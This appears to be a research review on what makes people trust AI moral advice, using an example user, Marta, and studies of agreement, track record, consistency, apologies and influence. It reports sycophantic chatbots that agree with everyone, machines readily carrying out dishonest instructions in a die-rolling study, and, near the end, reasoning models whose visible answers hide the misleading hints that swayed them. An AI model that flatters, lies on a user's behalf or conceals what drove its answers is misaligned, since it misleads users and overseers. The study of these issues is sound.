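Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people judged algorithms as fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favoured them. Their own experiments don't separate the effect of agreement from that of flattery. Participants rated how right they had been only after the conversation, so we don't know who had started out feeling guilty. The affirming chatbot would have contradicted someone who felt guilty, but she might have been very glad to hear what it said. In a similar example from Cheng and colleagues, a user says she thinks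 she did something wrong, and the chatbot both contradicts and flatters her by replying that she did what was right for her.

In Myers and Everett's studies, by contrast, participants had no personal stake in whether someone redirected poisonous gas in a hospital or oxygen on a submarine, yet agreement still had a large effect on trust. Self-interest therefore can't be the whole explanation. To measure how much self-interest adds, researchers could ask people for their opinion on a real conflict of their own before the chat, then give some of them a verdict that matched their opinion but went against their interests, such as being told to make an apology they already thought they owed. If those people trusted the advisor as much as people whose verdict matched both their opinion and their interests, opinion would matter more than interest.

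### One verdict or shared values

Agreement about one case is also weak evidence that an advisor has values similar to the user's. A utilitarian might tell Marta to reveal the debts because silence would do more harm, and a strict believer in honesty might say the same because her brother-in-law has asked a direct question. They would give her opposite advice if lying would benefit everyone.

People seem to partly discount agreement when it comes from a machine. Myers and Everett asked participants whether they expected an advisor's view to match their own on a different moral problem. The more people agreed with a human advisor, the more they expected to agree with that advisor again, but this did not hold for AI advisors. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. People trusted an advisor most when they agreed with its advice and also expected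 to agree in future. This fits the idea that people trust advisors who share their values, beyond liking a single verdict, but they may also have expected future agreement because they already trusted the advisor.

A sycophantic chatbot is the extreme case of agreement without shared values. It would tell Marta that she was right to speak, but it would also have approved if she had kept quiet. An advisor who shared her values would sometimes tell her that she had failed to live up to them.

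### When agreement is a good reason to trust

It can be perfectly reasonable to trust an advisor more because it agrees with you. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marta is 70 per cent sure that she should tell her brother-in-law. A good advisor gets questions like this right 80 per cent of the time, and a poor one 50 per cent. There are only two possible answers, so a good advisor will agree with her if both are right or both are wrong:

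0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Suppose a good advisor agrees with a user 62 per cent of the time and a poor one agrees half the time. If the user initially thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good or poor, its agreement should raise her estimate of the chance that it is good slightly, from 50 per cent to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.50), or about 55 per cent.

The gain disappears if the chatbot agrees with everyone, because it would then have agreed with Marta whether or not it was a good advisor, so she should stay at 50 per cent. It also disappears if her own opinion is no better than a guess, because a good advisor would then agree with her only half the time, just like a poor one. Her opinion could easily be that unreliable if she holds it because it suits her. Agreement is therefore a poor test of an advisor in personal conflicts, where the user is often biased and usually reveals to the chatbot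 which answer she wants.

Some people will object that moral questions have no right answers of this kind, so Marta should simply look for an advisor who shares her values. They are partly right. Some agreement about values is part of what makes an advisor seem trustworthy, because integrity in the standard model depends on principles the truster accepts. A religious patient might reasonably want advice about the end of life from someone who shares her faith. But shared values help less when the values themselves are in doubt. If Marta's family has always protected blood relatives at the expense of in-laws, an advisor with the same outlook will never ask whether her brother-in-law deserves better.

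To check whether the chatbot is simply agreeing with her, Marta can describe the situation without saying what she thinks, or tell the story from her sister's side. Naveed and Fain tested their chatbots in a similar way. They used pairs of accounts that described the same conflict from opposite perspectives, and counted how often a chatbot told both people that they were not at fault. The answers can legitimately differ somewhat, because each side knows and mentions different facts. But if the chatbot told Marta that she had to speak and told her "sister" that Marta had no right to, its agreement would be very weak evidence for either view.

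## Track record and consistency

Many people consult the same chatbot for months, so they can judge it on more than whether it agreed with them in one case. Marta may remember that it once helped her settle a row with a colleague, which is some evidence of the quality of its past advice. Her friend's remark that it had been useful adds to its reputation. If it told Marta to keep one relative's secret and reveal another's, she may wonder whether it treats similar cases consistently. If it once encouraged her to read her son's diary, she may hold that against it on moral grounds, even if the advice worked.

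Useless advice in the past suggests that a chatbot lacks ability, while a past moral wrong casts doubt on its goodwill or principles. Inconsistency could point to either problem, since a chatbot that contradicts itself might be confused or have no principles to apply.

### A chatbot that had given absurd advice

Landes and colleagues tested the effect of past advice in their second experiment, with 490 people in the UK. They used almost the same procedure as in their experiment on good, missing and absurd reasons, but this time AdviceAI always gave sensible reasons for its final advice about the laptop or used car. It recommended the selfish option to some participants and the altruistic option to others.

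The researchers also varied the advice AdviceAI gave beforehand, while participants tried it out on other problems. Some participants got useful answers, while others got a version the researchers had instructed to give advice that "looks useful but is actually not useful at all". Two participants asked what to do about colleagues who don't pull their weight in group projects. The useful version suggested a private meeting with the manager and specific examples of the participant's own work, while the other recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants.

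This history accounted for roughly 22 per cent of the variation in people's final trust ratings of AdviceAI, compared with 9 per cent for whether the final advice was altruistic or selfish. People who had seen the absurd answers also said they would be less willing to follow AdviceAI's advice.

But they had just followed it as much as everyone else. The table shows how far judgements moved on the 100-point scale, calculated from Landes and colleagues' estimates.

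| Final advice | After sensible answers | After absurd answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 17.6 points more selfish | 17.6 points more selfish |
| Altruistic | 6.2 points more altruistic | 11.5 points more altruistic |

Adding the two movements in each column gives a measure of AdviceAI's influence, which was about 24 points after it gave sensible answers and 29 after it gave absurd ones. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .298), as a difference at least this large would appear about 30 per cent of the time if its earlier answers had no effect.

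This result doesn't rule out a real effect, but it limits how large one could plausibly be. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a bad record could plausibly have lowered AdviceAI's influence by up to 5 points or raised it by up to 15. A 5-point loss would be about a fifth of the good version's influence.

### Why the bad record may have mattered so little

The record consisted of only three exchanges, and participants quickly revised their opinion. After two absurd answers, including a recommendation of interpretive dance, they rated AdviceAI's advice at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, while people who had received sensible answers rated it at 38.0. A single sensible answer at the end raised the bad version's rating to 0.6, near the middle of the scale, while the good version's rating slipped to 30.5 after the final advice. People who have relied on a bad advisor for years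 would probably be harder to win over.

The cover story may have encouraged this forgiveness. The researchers told participants that AdviceAI was experimental and that their ratings would help fine-tune it. People who expect a prototype to be erratic have less reason to hold its earlier answers against it.

Participants could also judge the final advice for themselves, because they could see the reasons for selling a laptop at a higher price without relying on the advisor's record. A record should matter more when advice depends on something the user can't check. If the chatbot tells Marta that a mortgage lender is bound to discover the debts, she needs to know how often it is right about such things.

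Finally, the bad version was silly, which gave people reason to doubt its ability but little reason to doubt its values. A chatbot that had told them to blackmail their lazy colleagues might have lost more influence.

Landes and colleagues think people assess each answer as it comes, which could also explain the result. People can remember that a chatbot gave terrible advice, rate it poorly, and still accept its next suggestion if nothing seems wrong with it.

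### Reputation against performance

People who have never used a chatbot can judge it only by its reputation. *Performance rather than Reputation Affects Humans’ Trust towards an Artificial Agent*, a 2025 preprint by Fritz Becker and colleagues, tested how long a reputation affects trust once people see how the agent performs. The 253 participants first read a text that gave an artificial partner either a good or a bad reputation, then played a cooperative game similar to Tetris with it. The partner played well or badly regardless of its reputation.

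The players could choose one of four pieces and place it without time pressure. In Becker's *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust*, the researchers measured trusting behaviour by looking at when participants let their partner choose a piece. They also asked participants how much they trusted the partner, after reading the text and again after playing.

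The partner's reputation affected how much people trusted it before the game. As soon as play began, people responded to the partner's performance instead, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of reputation. The partner's skill affected both how often people delegated to it and how much they said they trusted it afterwards. Trust ratings changed most when the reputation turned out to be wrong.

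So performance changed people's behaviour in the game, whereas AdviceAI's record changed only their ratings. This may be because a player who leaves a choice to the partner does not yet know what it will choose, so she has to rely on its previous moves, while someone who reads AdviceAI's advice can evaluate it before deciding whether to accept it. If this is right, a track record should matter more when people let an AI make a moral decision than when they only ask for its opinion.

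People also get much poorer feedback on moral advice than on Tetris moves, where a badly placed piece immediately leaves a visible gap. If Marta tells her brother-in-law about the debts and the marriage breaks down, she won't know whether it would have broken down anyway. Even if she knew, that wouldn't settle whether she was right to tell him. A moral advisor's reputation might last longer because experience rarely refutes it.

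There is little direct evidence on how trust in AI moral advice changes with experience. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) introduces a story about Wharton School research by commenting that people trust AI's guidance more as they are exposed to it. The story appears to describe Meincke and colleagues' experiment with advice from GPT-4 and Appiah. That experiment compared different groups answering different questions, so it does not show that anyone's trust grew with use.

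### Advisors who change their answers

People can notice that an advisor is inconsistent without knowing which of its answers was right. Myers and Everett relied on this in two studies that showed participants several advisors' responses to three versions of the same dilemma. In Study 3a, 189 people in the UK read about a man who could save five people by smothering a crying baby in a cellar with his hand. In one variation he would use a pillow, and in another he would save 100 people.

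Study 3b gave 377 participants a new dilemma. An armed man has planted explosives at a small company and will cancel the explosion only if James, who works there, kills a random colleague. The table shows whether each advisor said James should kill the colleague.

| Advisor | James can save 5 people | Julie, not James, can save 5 people | James can save about 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
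| Consistently rule-based | No | No | No |
| Swayed by the number of lives | No | No | Yes |
| Swayed by an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

Study 3a had the same advisors as Study 3b except for the consistent utilitarian, which always recommended killing. Myers and Everett predicted that participants would most trust the advisor that changed its answer only when many more lives were at stake, because it responded to something that matters morally. Instead, in both studies participants trusted the consistently rule-based advisor most and the one swayed by an irrelevant detail least. In Study 3b, participants trusted the advisor that changed its answer to save 1,000 people no more than the consistent utilitarian.

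Study 3a left some doubt about whether participants saw the larger number as a good reason, because most of them thought it was wrong to smother the baby even to save 100 people. For Study 3b, Myers and Everett chose a dilemma that had divided people more evenly in a small pilot study. Participants agreed about equally with the rule-based advisor and the one swayed by the number of lives, but still trusted the rule-based one more. A difference in agreement therefore can't explain the difference in trust.

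Myers and Everett conclude that people generally trust consistent advisors more than those who change their minds, even for a good reason. This conclusion fits the rule-based advisor better than the utilitarian one, who was just as consistent but was trusted no more than the advisor swayed by numbers. Consistency and refusing to kill both seem to earn trust. The rule-based advisor had both advantages, while the other two each had only part of them.

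None of the advisors gave reasons for changing their answers, which may have made a thoughtful change look like wavering. If an advisor had explained from the start that the rule against killing is outweighed when enough lives are at stake, its "no" for five people and "yes" for 1,000 would both have followed from one principle, and people might have considered it consistent. In practice, a good advisor must sometimes give different advice in cases that look alike. For example, Marta's chatbot could sensibly tell her to keep quiet about a surprise party but to speak up about a debt.

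Participants rated the advisors before learning that any of them might be an AI, so these results are about advisors in general. Myers and Everett then revealed that at least one was an AI and asked participants to guess which. In Study 3a, people thought the advisor swayed by an irrelevant detail was the most likely to be an AI. When Study 3b added a consistent utilitarian, 48.5 per cent chose that one, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The consistently rule-based advisor, whom people trusted most, was also the one they most often thought was human (38.2 per cent). People may therefore expect an AI to be consistent but still distrust the principles it applies.

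### Lucky answers and unforgiven mistakes

In Study 3b, participants who agreed more with an advisor also trusted it more, except with the advisor that was swayed by an irrelevant detail. Participants probably saw their agreement with such an erratic advisor as a coincidence.

People may see a single good answer from an AI as a coincidence. In Myers and Everett's first two studies, people who agreed more with a human advisor were more likely to expect that advisor's view to match theirs on a different moral problem, but people who agreed more with an AI were, if anything, less likely to expect this. The difference between human and AI advisors was small in the first study and about twice as large in the second (standardised effects of 0.10 and 0.19).

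The question was a little awkward, because it asked even people who had disagreed with the advice whether it would "again match" their view. Each advisor had also given only one answer, so the result suggests that an AI is slower than a human to start building a record. It doesn't show that the AI never catches up, since a series of good answers would be harder to attribute to luck.

People may forgive machines less than humans for mistakes. This idea goes back to research on statistical models by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. Myers and Everett cite it for the finding that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to be fallible, so a machine's error disappoints them more.

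Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, describe the later evidence as ambiguous. In some studies, people lost more trust in machinelike partners than in humanlike ones after a violation. In others, people initially overestimated the human's reliability rather than the machine's, or trusted both equally. Trust in AdviceAI recovered quickly after its mistakes, but Landes and colleagues did not test whether trust in a human advisor with the same record would have recovered faster.

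### Doing wrong and merely failing

Moral wrongs are hard to compare with ordinary failures because one may do more damage than the other. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), co-written by Zahra Rezaei Khavas and Paul Robinette, describes a simple computer game that avoids this problem. A robot's human partner and their team lose the same number of points whether the robot performs badly or breaks moral trust, so the size of the loss can't explain any difference in how people react.

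Small experiments suggest that people separate moral trust from performance trust. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used Malle and Ullman's questionnaire to track trust in a small humanoid robot. After the robot violated participants' trust, moral trust fell significantly but performance trust did not change reliably. With only 14 participants, the study could easily have missed a real fall in performance trust.

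Kox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a lack of ability, but judged a human more harshly for a lack of benevolence or integrity. This fits the claim that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions. But people don't necessarily excuse machines for moral wrongs. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of humans and AI, reports that ethical transgressions in military simulations, such as harming civilians, eroded trust and raised doubts about the AI's judgement.

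Kox and colleagues argue that many experiments on moral violations use implausible robots that pursue money or put themselves first. They think a real robot is more likely to cause harm through a trade-off, such as putting the team's goals above one person's safety. They tested this with 44 students, mostly Dutch, who played scouts in a computer game about a military mission. A virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned them of explosives.

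During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of the participant without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner then explained this as an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it explained this as a choice, saying that it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

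| Explanation | Trait | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

A partner that admitted an error regained nearly all of its perceived benevolence and integrity, but less than half of the perceived ability it had lost. A partner that explained its choice regained some perceived ability but hardly any integrity, and seemed even less benevolent than before the explanation. Participants had presumably assumed the explosion was an accident until the partner told them it had knowingly risked their safety.

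Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human and the robot, but with 22 participants in each group they could have missed a moderate one. They also had no condition without an explanation, so some of the recovery after an error may have come from continuing the mission without another explosion. The comparison between the two explanations is more reliable because every participant heard both.

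These results seem to conflict with the larger experiments described earlier, in which robots regained more trust by justifying their actions than by merely explaining them. The partner in Kox and colleagues' game did appeal to a value by saying that speed was worth the risk. But speed may have seemed a poor reason for endangering someone, especially to the person in danger. A justification may repair trust only if people can respect the value behind it, even when they would have decided differently.

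The distinction between errors and choices is especially awkward for an AI moral advisor. Suppose Marta's chatbot once advised her to tell her manager about a colleague's illness, and this badly hurt the colleague. The chatbot could say that it had made an error and missed the part of her message where she called the illness confidential. Or it could say that it had chosen to put the team's needs above the colleague's privacy. That would reveal its priorities, and Marta might expect it to treat her sister the same way.

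### Apologising and explaining

Research on repairing trust mostly concerns robots that fail at practical tasks. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises this work and concludes that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective responses. Detailed explanations work better than general ones. People also trust a robot more when it tries to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than when it does nothing. For a moral advisor, the closest equivalent would be to withdraw the bad advice and suggest how the user might make amends.

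But a response that restores trust after a mistake may not restore it after a moral wrong. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* draws on research about human relationships to argue that failures of competence call for an explanation of the cause, while breaches of integrity require a different response. The paper treats most algorithmic errors as failures of competence, which is reasonable for financial calculations but less so for moral advice.

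*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots for different kinds of breakdown. Participants preferred the explanatory apology in every case except a sexist answer, where the explanation sounded to them like an attempt to justify the sexism instead of taking responsibility for it. The researchers recommend that a chatbot acknowledge the harm, take clear responsibility and give context without making excuses. The study measured preferences between apologies, so it doesn't show how much trust any of them would restore.

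But taking responsibility is not always the best way to restore trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with a robot that deviated from a person's instructions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it blamed its own integrity. By contrast, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies that accepted blame worked better than denials, and denials were sometimes worse than saying nothing. Kox and colleagues report a similar disagreement over whether a denial or an apology works better after a breach of integrity.

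One reason for the disagreement may be that people respond to an explanation's believability as well as its form. A robot's explanation that an obstacle was in its path may well be true. So may a chatbot's explanation that its training data caused a sexist answer, but users can hear this as an excuse because they see the answer as the chatbot's own.

Attempts to repair trust seem to lose their effect with repetition, whatever form they take. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. *When Robots Say No* describes what seems to be the same experiment and adds that no strategy completely repaired trust in the robot's integrity.

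Promises to improve are particularly risky. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke such a promise than after it used a simpler repair strategy and then failed again. The failure alone may show only a lack of skill, but breaking a promise is also a breach of integrity.

A chatbot is also in a weak position to make promises, because its maker can replace the underlying model while keeping the name. Later versions of ChatGPT, for example, stopped taking sides in the trolley problem. If Marta's chatbot promises to respect confidences from now on, the model she consults next year may not be the one that made the promise. The new model also wouldn't necessarily deserve blame for the old one's advice.

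## Following advice from an AI one distrusts

Marta can think poorly of her chatbot and still follow its advice. Most of the features covered so far affect how people rate an AI, but several of them hardly affect how much its advice influences them. AdviceAI's ratings fell when it had a record of absurd answers and rose when it gave good reasons, but neither reliably changed its influence. In 12 countries, people trusted AI advisors less than human ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice.

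Landes and colleagues studied this gap by attributing the same advice to different sources. In their first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to skip a birthday party for a concert by a favourite band. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, which were always altruistic for some participants and always selfish for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy.

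People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher or to ChatGPT did not reliably change this gap. Participants did rate the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also found him more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. However, they rated the advice on these dilemmas about equally good under either name.

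The experiment is too small to show that the two names were equally influential. The margin of error on the difference between them is about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The case for equal influence depends on other studies finding the same thing.

### Advisors that people had reason to distrust

Five years earlier, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, had tried to make an AI look untrustworthy. Their 1,593 American participants imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger, as recruiters with one job to fill, prosecutors deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or health officials allocating a place on the waiting list for a kidney. An advisor told them either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it wasn't. The table shows what percentage then leaned towards the friend.

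| Advisor | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43 | 23 | 20 |
| AI that imitates impartial people | 34 | 20 | 14 |
| AI whose basis is unknown | 32 | 21 | 11 |
| AI that imitates convicted criminals | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Convicted criminal | 27 | 28 | −1 |

Participants ignored the human criminal's advice, so they were evidently able to discount a dubious advisor. But the AI that imitated criminals influenced them as much as the impartial person did.

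Krügel and colleagues did not measure how much participants trusted each advisor, so we don't know whether anyone distrusted the AI. Some participants may have assumed that whoever built an ethical advisor out of criminals' judgements had a good reason. The researchers also ran the group with the human criminal after the group with the AI, instead of assigning people to the groups at random.

Participants hardly noticed how susceptible they were to the advice. Only about a quarter said they would have judged differently without it, but more than half thought most other participants would have.

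The same researchers tested ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem in a 2023 study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. People's answers moved towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. The team found the same in a later footbridge experiment, as did Landes and colleagues with everyday problems. Less evidence supports the result about criminals. AdviceAI's bad record is only partly comparable, because it cast doubt on the chatbot's competence rather than its morals.

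### Four studies in Regensburg

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) compared human and AI advisors in four online studies for a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. The participants were German speakers, many of them students. ChatGPT supplied the advice, which always included a short justification.

| Study (participants) | Task | Human advisor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,168) | Nine dilemmas, from taking the train or the bus to sacrificing a life | A moral expert | Rule-based advice raised the odds of a rule-based choice by 75% from the AI and 78% from the expert; utilitarian advice had no reliable effect from either |
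| 2 (754) | Twenty everyday choices between selfish and altruistic options | The majority view in a survey | Selfish and altruistic advice both worked, from both advisors |
| 3 (361) | Four dilemmas, with advice from an AI and a human together | A person shown in a photograph | When the two disagreed, people followed each about equally often |
| 4 (356) | Four dilemmas, decided before and after advice | An earlier participant, with a portrait | Opposing advice changed some decisions, with no reliable difference between advisors |

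Wolff concludes that AI and human advisors did not differ meaningfully in influence. The human advisor was an expert in one study and an ordinary participant in another, so the result does not depend on one kind of human advisor.

But the advice often had little influence from anyone. In the first study, participants' choices matched the AI's advice 54.8 per cent of the time and the expert's 54.1 per cent. The software chose which option to recommend at random, so a match of about 50 per cent would mean no influence at all. If it recommended each option equally often, the gap in choices between people who received opposite advice from the AI was

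2 × (54.8 − 50) = 9.6 percentage points.

The equivalent gaps in the footbridge experiment were between 43 and 59 points. When advice has this little effect on people, an unpopular label can't reduce it much.

The second study also had an exception. When a dilemma affected strangers, altruistic advice influenced participants more if it came from a human. Wolff had expected the human to have this advantage in dilemmas about people close to the participant, but it did not appear there. This unpredicted result could be a fluke, but it is a reason not to treat human and AI advisors as interchangeable.

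The third study put the two advisors in competition. Wolff randomly swapped which text carried which label and excluded people who could not say which advisor had recommended what, so the remaining participants had noticed the labels. In the sacrificial dilemmas, people with a more favourable attitude to AI were more likely to side with the AI, while people who felt similar to the human advisor, or were the same sex, were less likely to. An even split overall can therefore result from opposing preferences that cancel out.

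Ratings of an advisor's helpfulness were the most consistent predictor of whose advice people followed. But people gave these ratings after deciding, so, as Wolff acknowledges, they may have called an advisor helpful because it had recommended what they chose.

The fourth study comes closest to measuring a change of mind. The table shows how many people switched to the other option after receiving advice against their first decision.

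| Dilemma | Switched to the rule-based or altruistic option | Switched to the utilitarian or selfish option |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 10 of 31 (32%) | 5 of 103 (5%) |
| Another sacrificial dilemma | 7 of 52 (13%) | 12 of 91 (13%) |
| A neighbour | 17 of 48 (35%) | 11 of 97 (11%) |
| A homeless man | 14 of 57 (25%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

Opposing advice reversed 85 of 569 decisions, or about 15 per cent. People who did not switch still tended to move toward the advice on the response scale. As in the third study, helpfulness ratings predicted who followed the advice, which here meant revising a decision.

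Wolff attributes the difference between the columns to social norms, which favour altruism and rules against killing. The same pattern would appear if people with a minority opinion were less sure of it, since the first column contains the people who started out in the minority. The advice did have some effect, because an estimated 24 per cent of people who first made a selfish choice abandoned it when the advice opposed it, compared with 7 per cent when the advice supported it.

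The third and fourth studies may not be independent. The dissertation describes their participants almost identically, listing 135 men and 219 women with the same average ages in both. Either many of the same people took part in both studies, or one of the tables is wrong.

### Explaining the gap

Several explanations could account for people following an AI that they rate poorly. They make different predictions.

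| Explanation | What people do | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| "Seems good enough" | Accept a recommendation unless something looks wrong with it | The source matters little, but obvious nonsense destroys the advice's influence |
| Saving effort | Use advice to avoid thinking the problem through | Advice makes decisions feel easier and counts for more in hard cases |
| Anchoring | Drift towards any answer they have just seen | Any source and any reasons will do |
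| Demand effects | Give the answer they think the researchers want | More movement when the purpose of the study is obvious |
| General attitudes | Rate AI as a kind of thing, but judge each piece of advice separately | The label changes ratings of the advisor but not of the text |
| An excuse | Treat advice as permission to do what they already wanted | Selfish advice works best, and people feel less responsible |

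Landes and colleagues favour the "seems good enough" check. They compare it to the way people treat computer code or a routine email from a chatbot, looking for anything that will obviously backfire without working out whether the whole thing is right. This fits their own experiments well, including the one in which absurd reasons drove people away from the advice. It fits the results with the criminals less well. The human criminal gave the same bare verdict as everyone else, so nothing in the advice itself could have failed the check. If people also check the advisor, the AI that imitated criminals should have failed too. Perhaps people are used to judging a human advisor's character but look only at what a machine produces.

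Wolff prefers the idea that advice saves effort, but the dissertation offers little direct support for it. In the first study, people did not follow advice more often in harder dilemmas. According to the statistical results, advice made the hardest dilemmas feel slightly harder, but according to the discussion, it made them feel easier. The second study found no reliable effect of advice on how easy the decisions felt.

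The elaboration likelihood model, the standard psychological account of persuasion behind this explanation, also raises a problem for it. According to the model, people who don't think hard about a message rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's expertise, so people who want to save effort should pay more attention to the label, not less. Wolff could reply that the recommendation is itself the shortcut, whoever makes it, but that would make the explanation similar to the "seems good enough" check. The dissertation proposes putting participants under time pressure, which would help test the effort explanation because only that explanation clearly predicts that hurried people will follow advice more.

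Anchoring occurs when a number or an answer pulls later judgements towards it, even if it carries no information. This would explain why labels and reasons add so little, but it can't be the whole explanation, because absurd reasons backfired and the human criminal had no influence, even though participants had just seen a clear recommendation in both cases.

Demand effects are harder to exclude. Someone who answers a question, reads advice and then answers the same question again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. This might have inflated the shifts in Wolff's fourth study and in the AdviceAI experiments. It is less of a worry in Landes and colleagues' first experiment and in the experiment with the criminals, where people gave only one answer to each dilemma. Researchers could measure anchoring and demand together by showing some participants a recommendation that was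 visibly picked by coin toss, because trust in an advisor could not explain any shift towards it.

Finally, people may be judging different things when they rate an AI and when they decide whether to follow its advice. The reliability of ChatGPT's moral advice depends on all the advice it might give, and people may rate it based on their general view of machines and morality. Whether to accept its suggestion about the birthday party depends mostly on the suggestion. Someone can consistently think that an AI is a poor moral advisor but is right this time. The first experiment by Landes and colleagues fits this explanation well, because the label lowered ratings of the advisor but not of the advice. In Wolff's first study, too, attitudes to AI did not predict whether people followed advice.

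General attitudes to AI can't explain every gap between ratings and behaviour, however. Participants changed their opinion of AdviceAI dramatically after a few exchanges, so they were rating that particular chatbot and not just AI in general. Yet its bad record did not reliably reduce its influence. Both explanations may apply, since the "seems good enough" check better explains this result and general attitudes better explain why people rate identical advice from a human and an AI differently.

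### Advice as an excuse

The remaining explanation is that people follow advice because it gives them an excuse. Krügel and colleagues suggest that their participants found the choice between friendship and duty burdensome, so they found it convenient to assume that the AI was trustworthy. The researchers had told participants that nobody would ever learn whether they followed the advice, so participants could have used it as an excuse only to themselves.

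The evidence from advice experiments is mixed. AdviceAI moved people further with selfish advice than with altruistic advice, even though they trusted it more when it was altruistic. But people already leaned towards the altruistic answer, so altruistic advice had less room to change their answers. In Wolff's fourth study, altruistic advice changed more minds than selfish advice did. In the second study, advice did not reliably make people feel less responsible. In the first, it had that effect only for the easiest problems, such as choosing between a train and a bus, where nobody needs a moral excuse.

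Results from Wolff's second study tentatively suggest that an AI might be better at giving people permission to be selfish than at pressing them to be altruistic. Compared with no advice, selfish advice raised the odds of a selfish choice by 65 per cent when it came from the AI and 46 per cent when it came from a human. Altruistic advice lowered those odds by 25 per cent when it came from the AI and 39 per cent when it came from a human. The margins of error overlap, so this possibility still needs testing.

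An AI can give people an excuse for dishonesty, and this is easier to see when they delegate a task than when they ask for advice. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues used a die-rolling task in which participants could earn more if a machine misreported the rolls. Participants sought more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal or train it on examples than when they had to spell out what it should report. The first two methods let them profit from false reports without explicitly requesting them.

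These participants did not need to trust the AI's moral judgement, and an AI with strict principles would have been less useful to them. The effect appeared even when delegation was compulsory, so it didn't arise only because dishonest people chose to delegate. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask for more cheating from machines than from human agents, but the machines were much more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

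Marta could use her chatbot in the same way. If her brother-in-law texts to ask if there is anything he should know, she might tell the chatbot to write him "something reassuring", and it might write the lie she was unwilling to type herself. Someone who saw only that she had let the chatbot handle a delicate moral matter could easily mistake this for trust.

Wolff also cites experiments by Leib and colleagues in which AI advice encouraged dishonesty, and telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reliably weaken its effect. This fits the idea that people use advice as an excuse, since someone who wants permission has little reason to examine its source. It fits the "seems good enough" check equally well. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the same advice to people who gain from following it and people who don't. If advice works mainly as an excuse, an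 unreliable advisor should keep its influence only over those who gain.

### Deciding whether to ask

In most of these experiments, participants received advice whether or not they wanted it. Outside the laboratory, distrust can also affect whom people ask in the first place. In Meincke and colleagues' research, people who had seen only the dilemmas usually said they would rather ask a human expert than an AI. Landes and colleagues therefore suggest that AI moral advisors may struggle to attract users, even if they can persuade those who consult them.

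Distrust may also matter more when people have something to lose by following the advice. Wolff cites earlier research in which people were less likely to follow an AI's advice in high-stakes decisions that affected them personally. This pattern did not appear in the second study's dilemmas about friends and relatives, but those were imaginary, and participants risked nothing by moving a slider towards honesty. Marta would have to make a phone call that might end her sister's marriage. If she had ignored doubts about the chatbot while reading its answer, they could well come back before she dialled.

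## Whether these features indicate a trustworthy system

Experiments on advice measure how people react to an AI, not how good it is, so Marta can't use them to judge whether her doubts about the chatbot are justified. That requires tests of the systems themselves. A cue is informative if trustworthy systems show it more often than untrustworthy ones, and weak if both show it about equally often. It is misleading if it gives people a false idea of how the system works or will behave.

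Developers have since replaced many of the models in these tests, so the exact figures may be out of date.

### Stated reasons

People think better of a chatbot that gives good reasons, perhaps because they assume those reasons led to its verdict. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test faithfulness, they add a cue to a question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

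*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before their visible answer. The models answered 498 exam questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the chain of thought and the visible answer for words that referred to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

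| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
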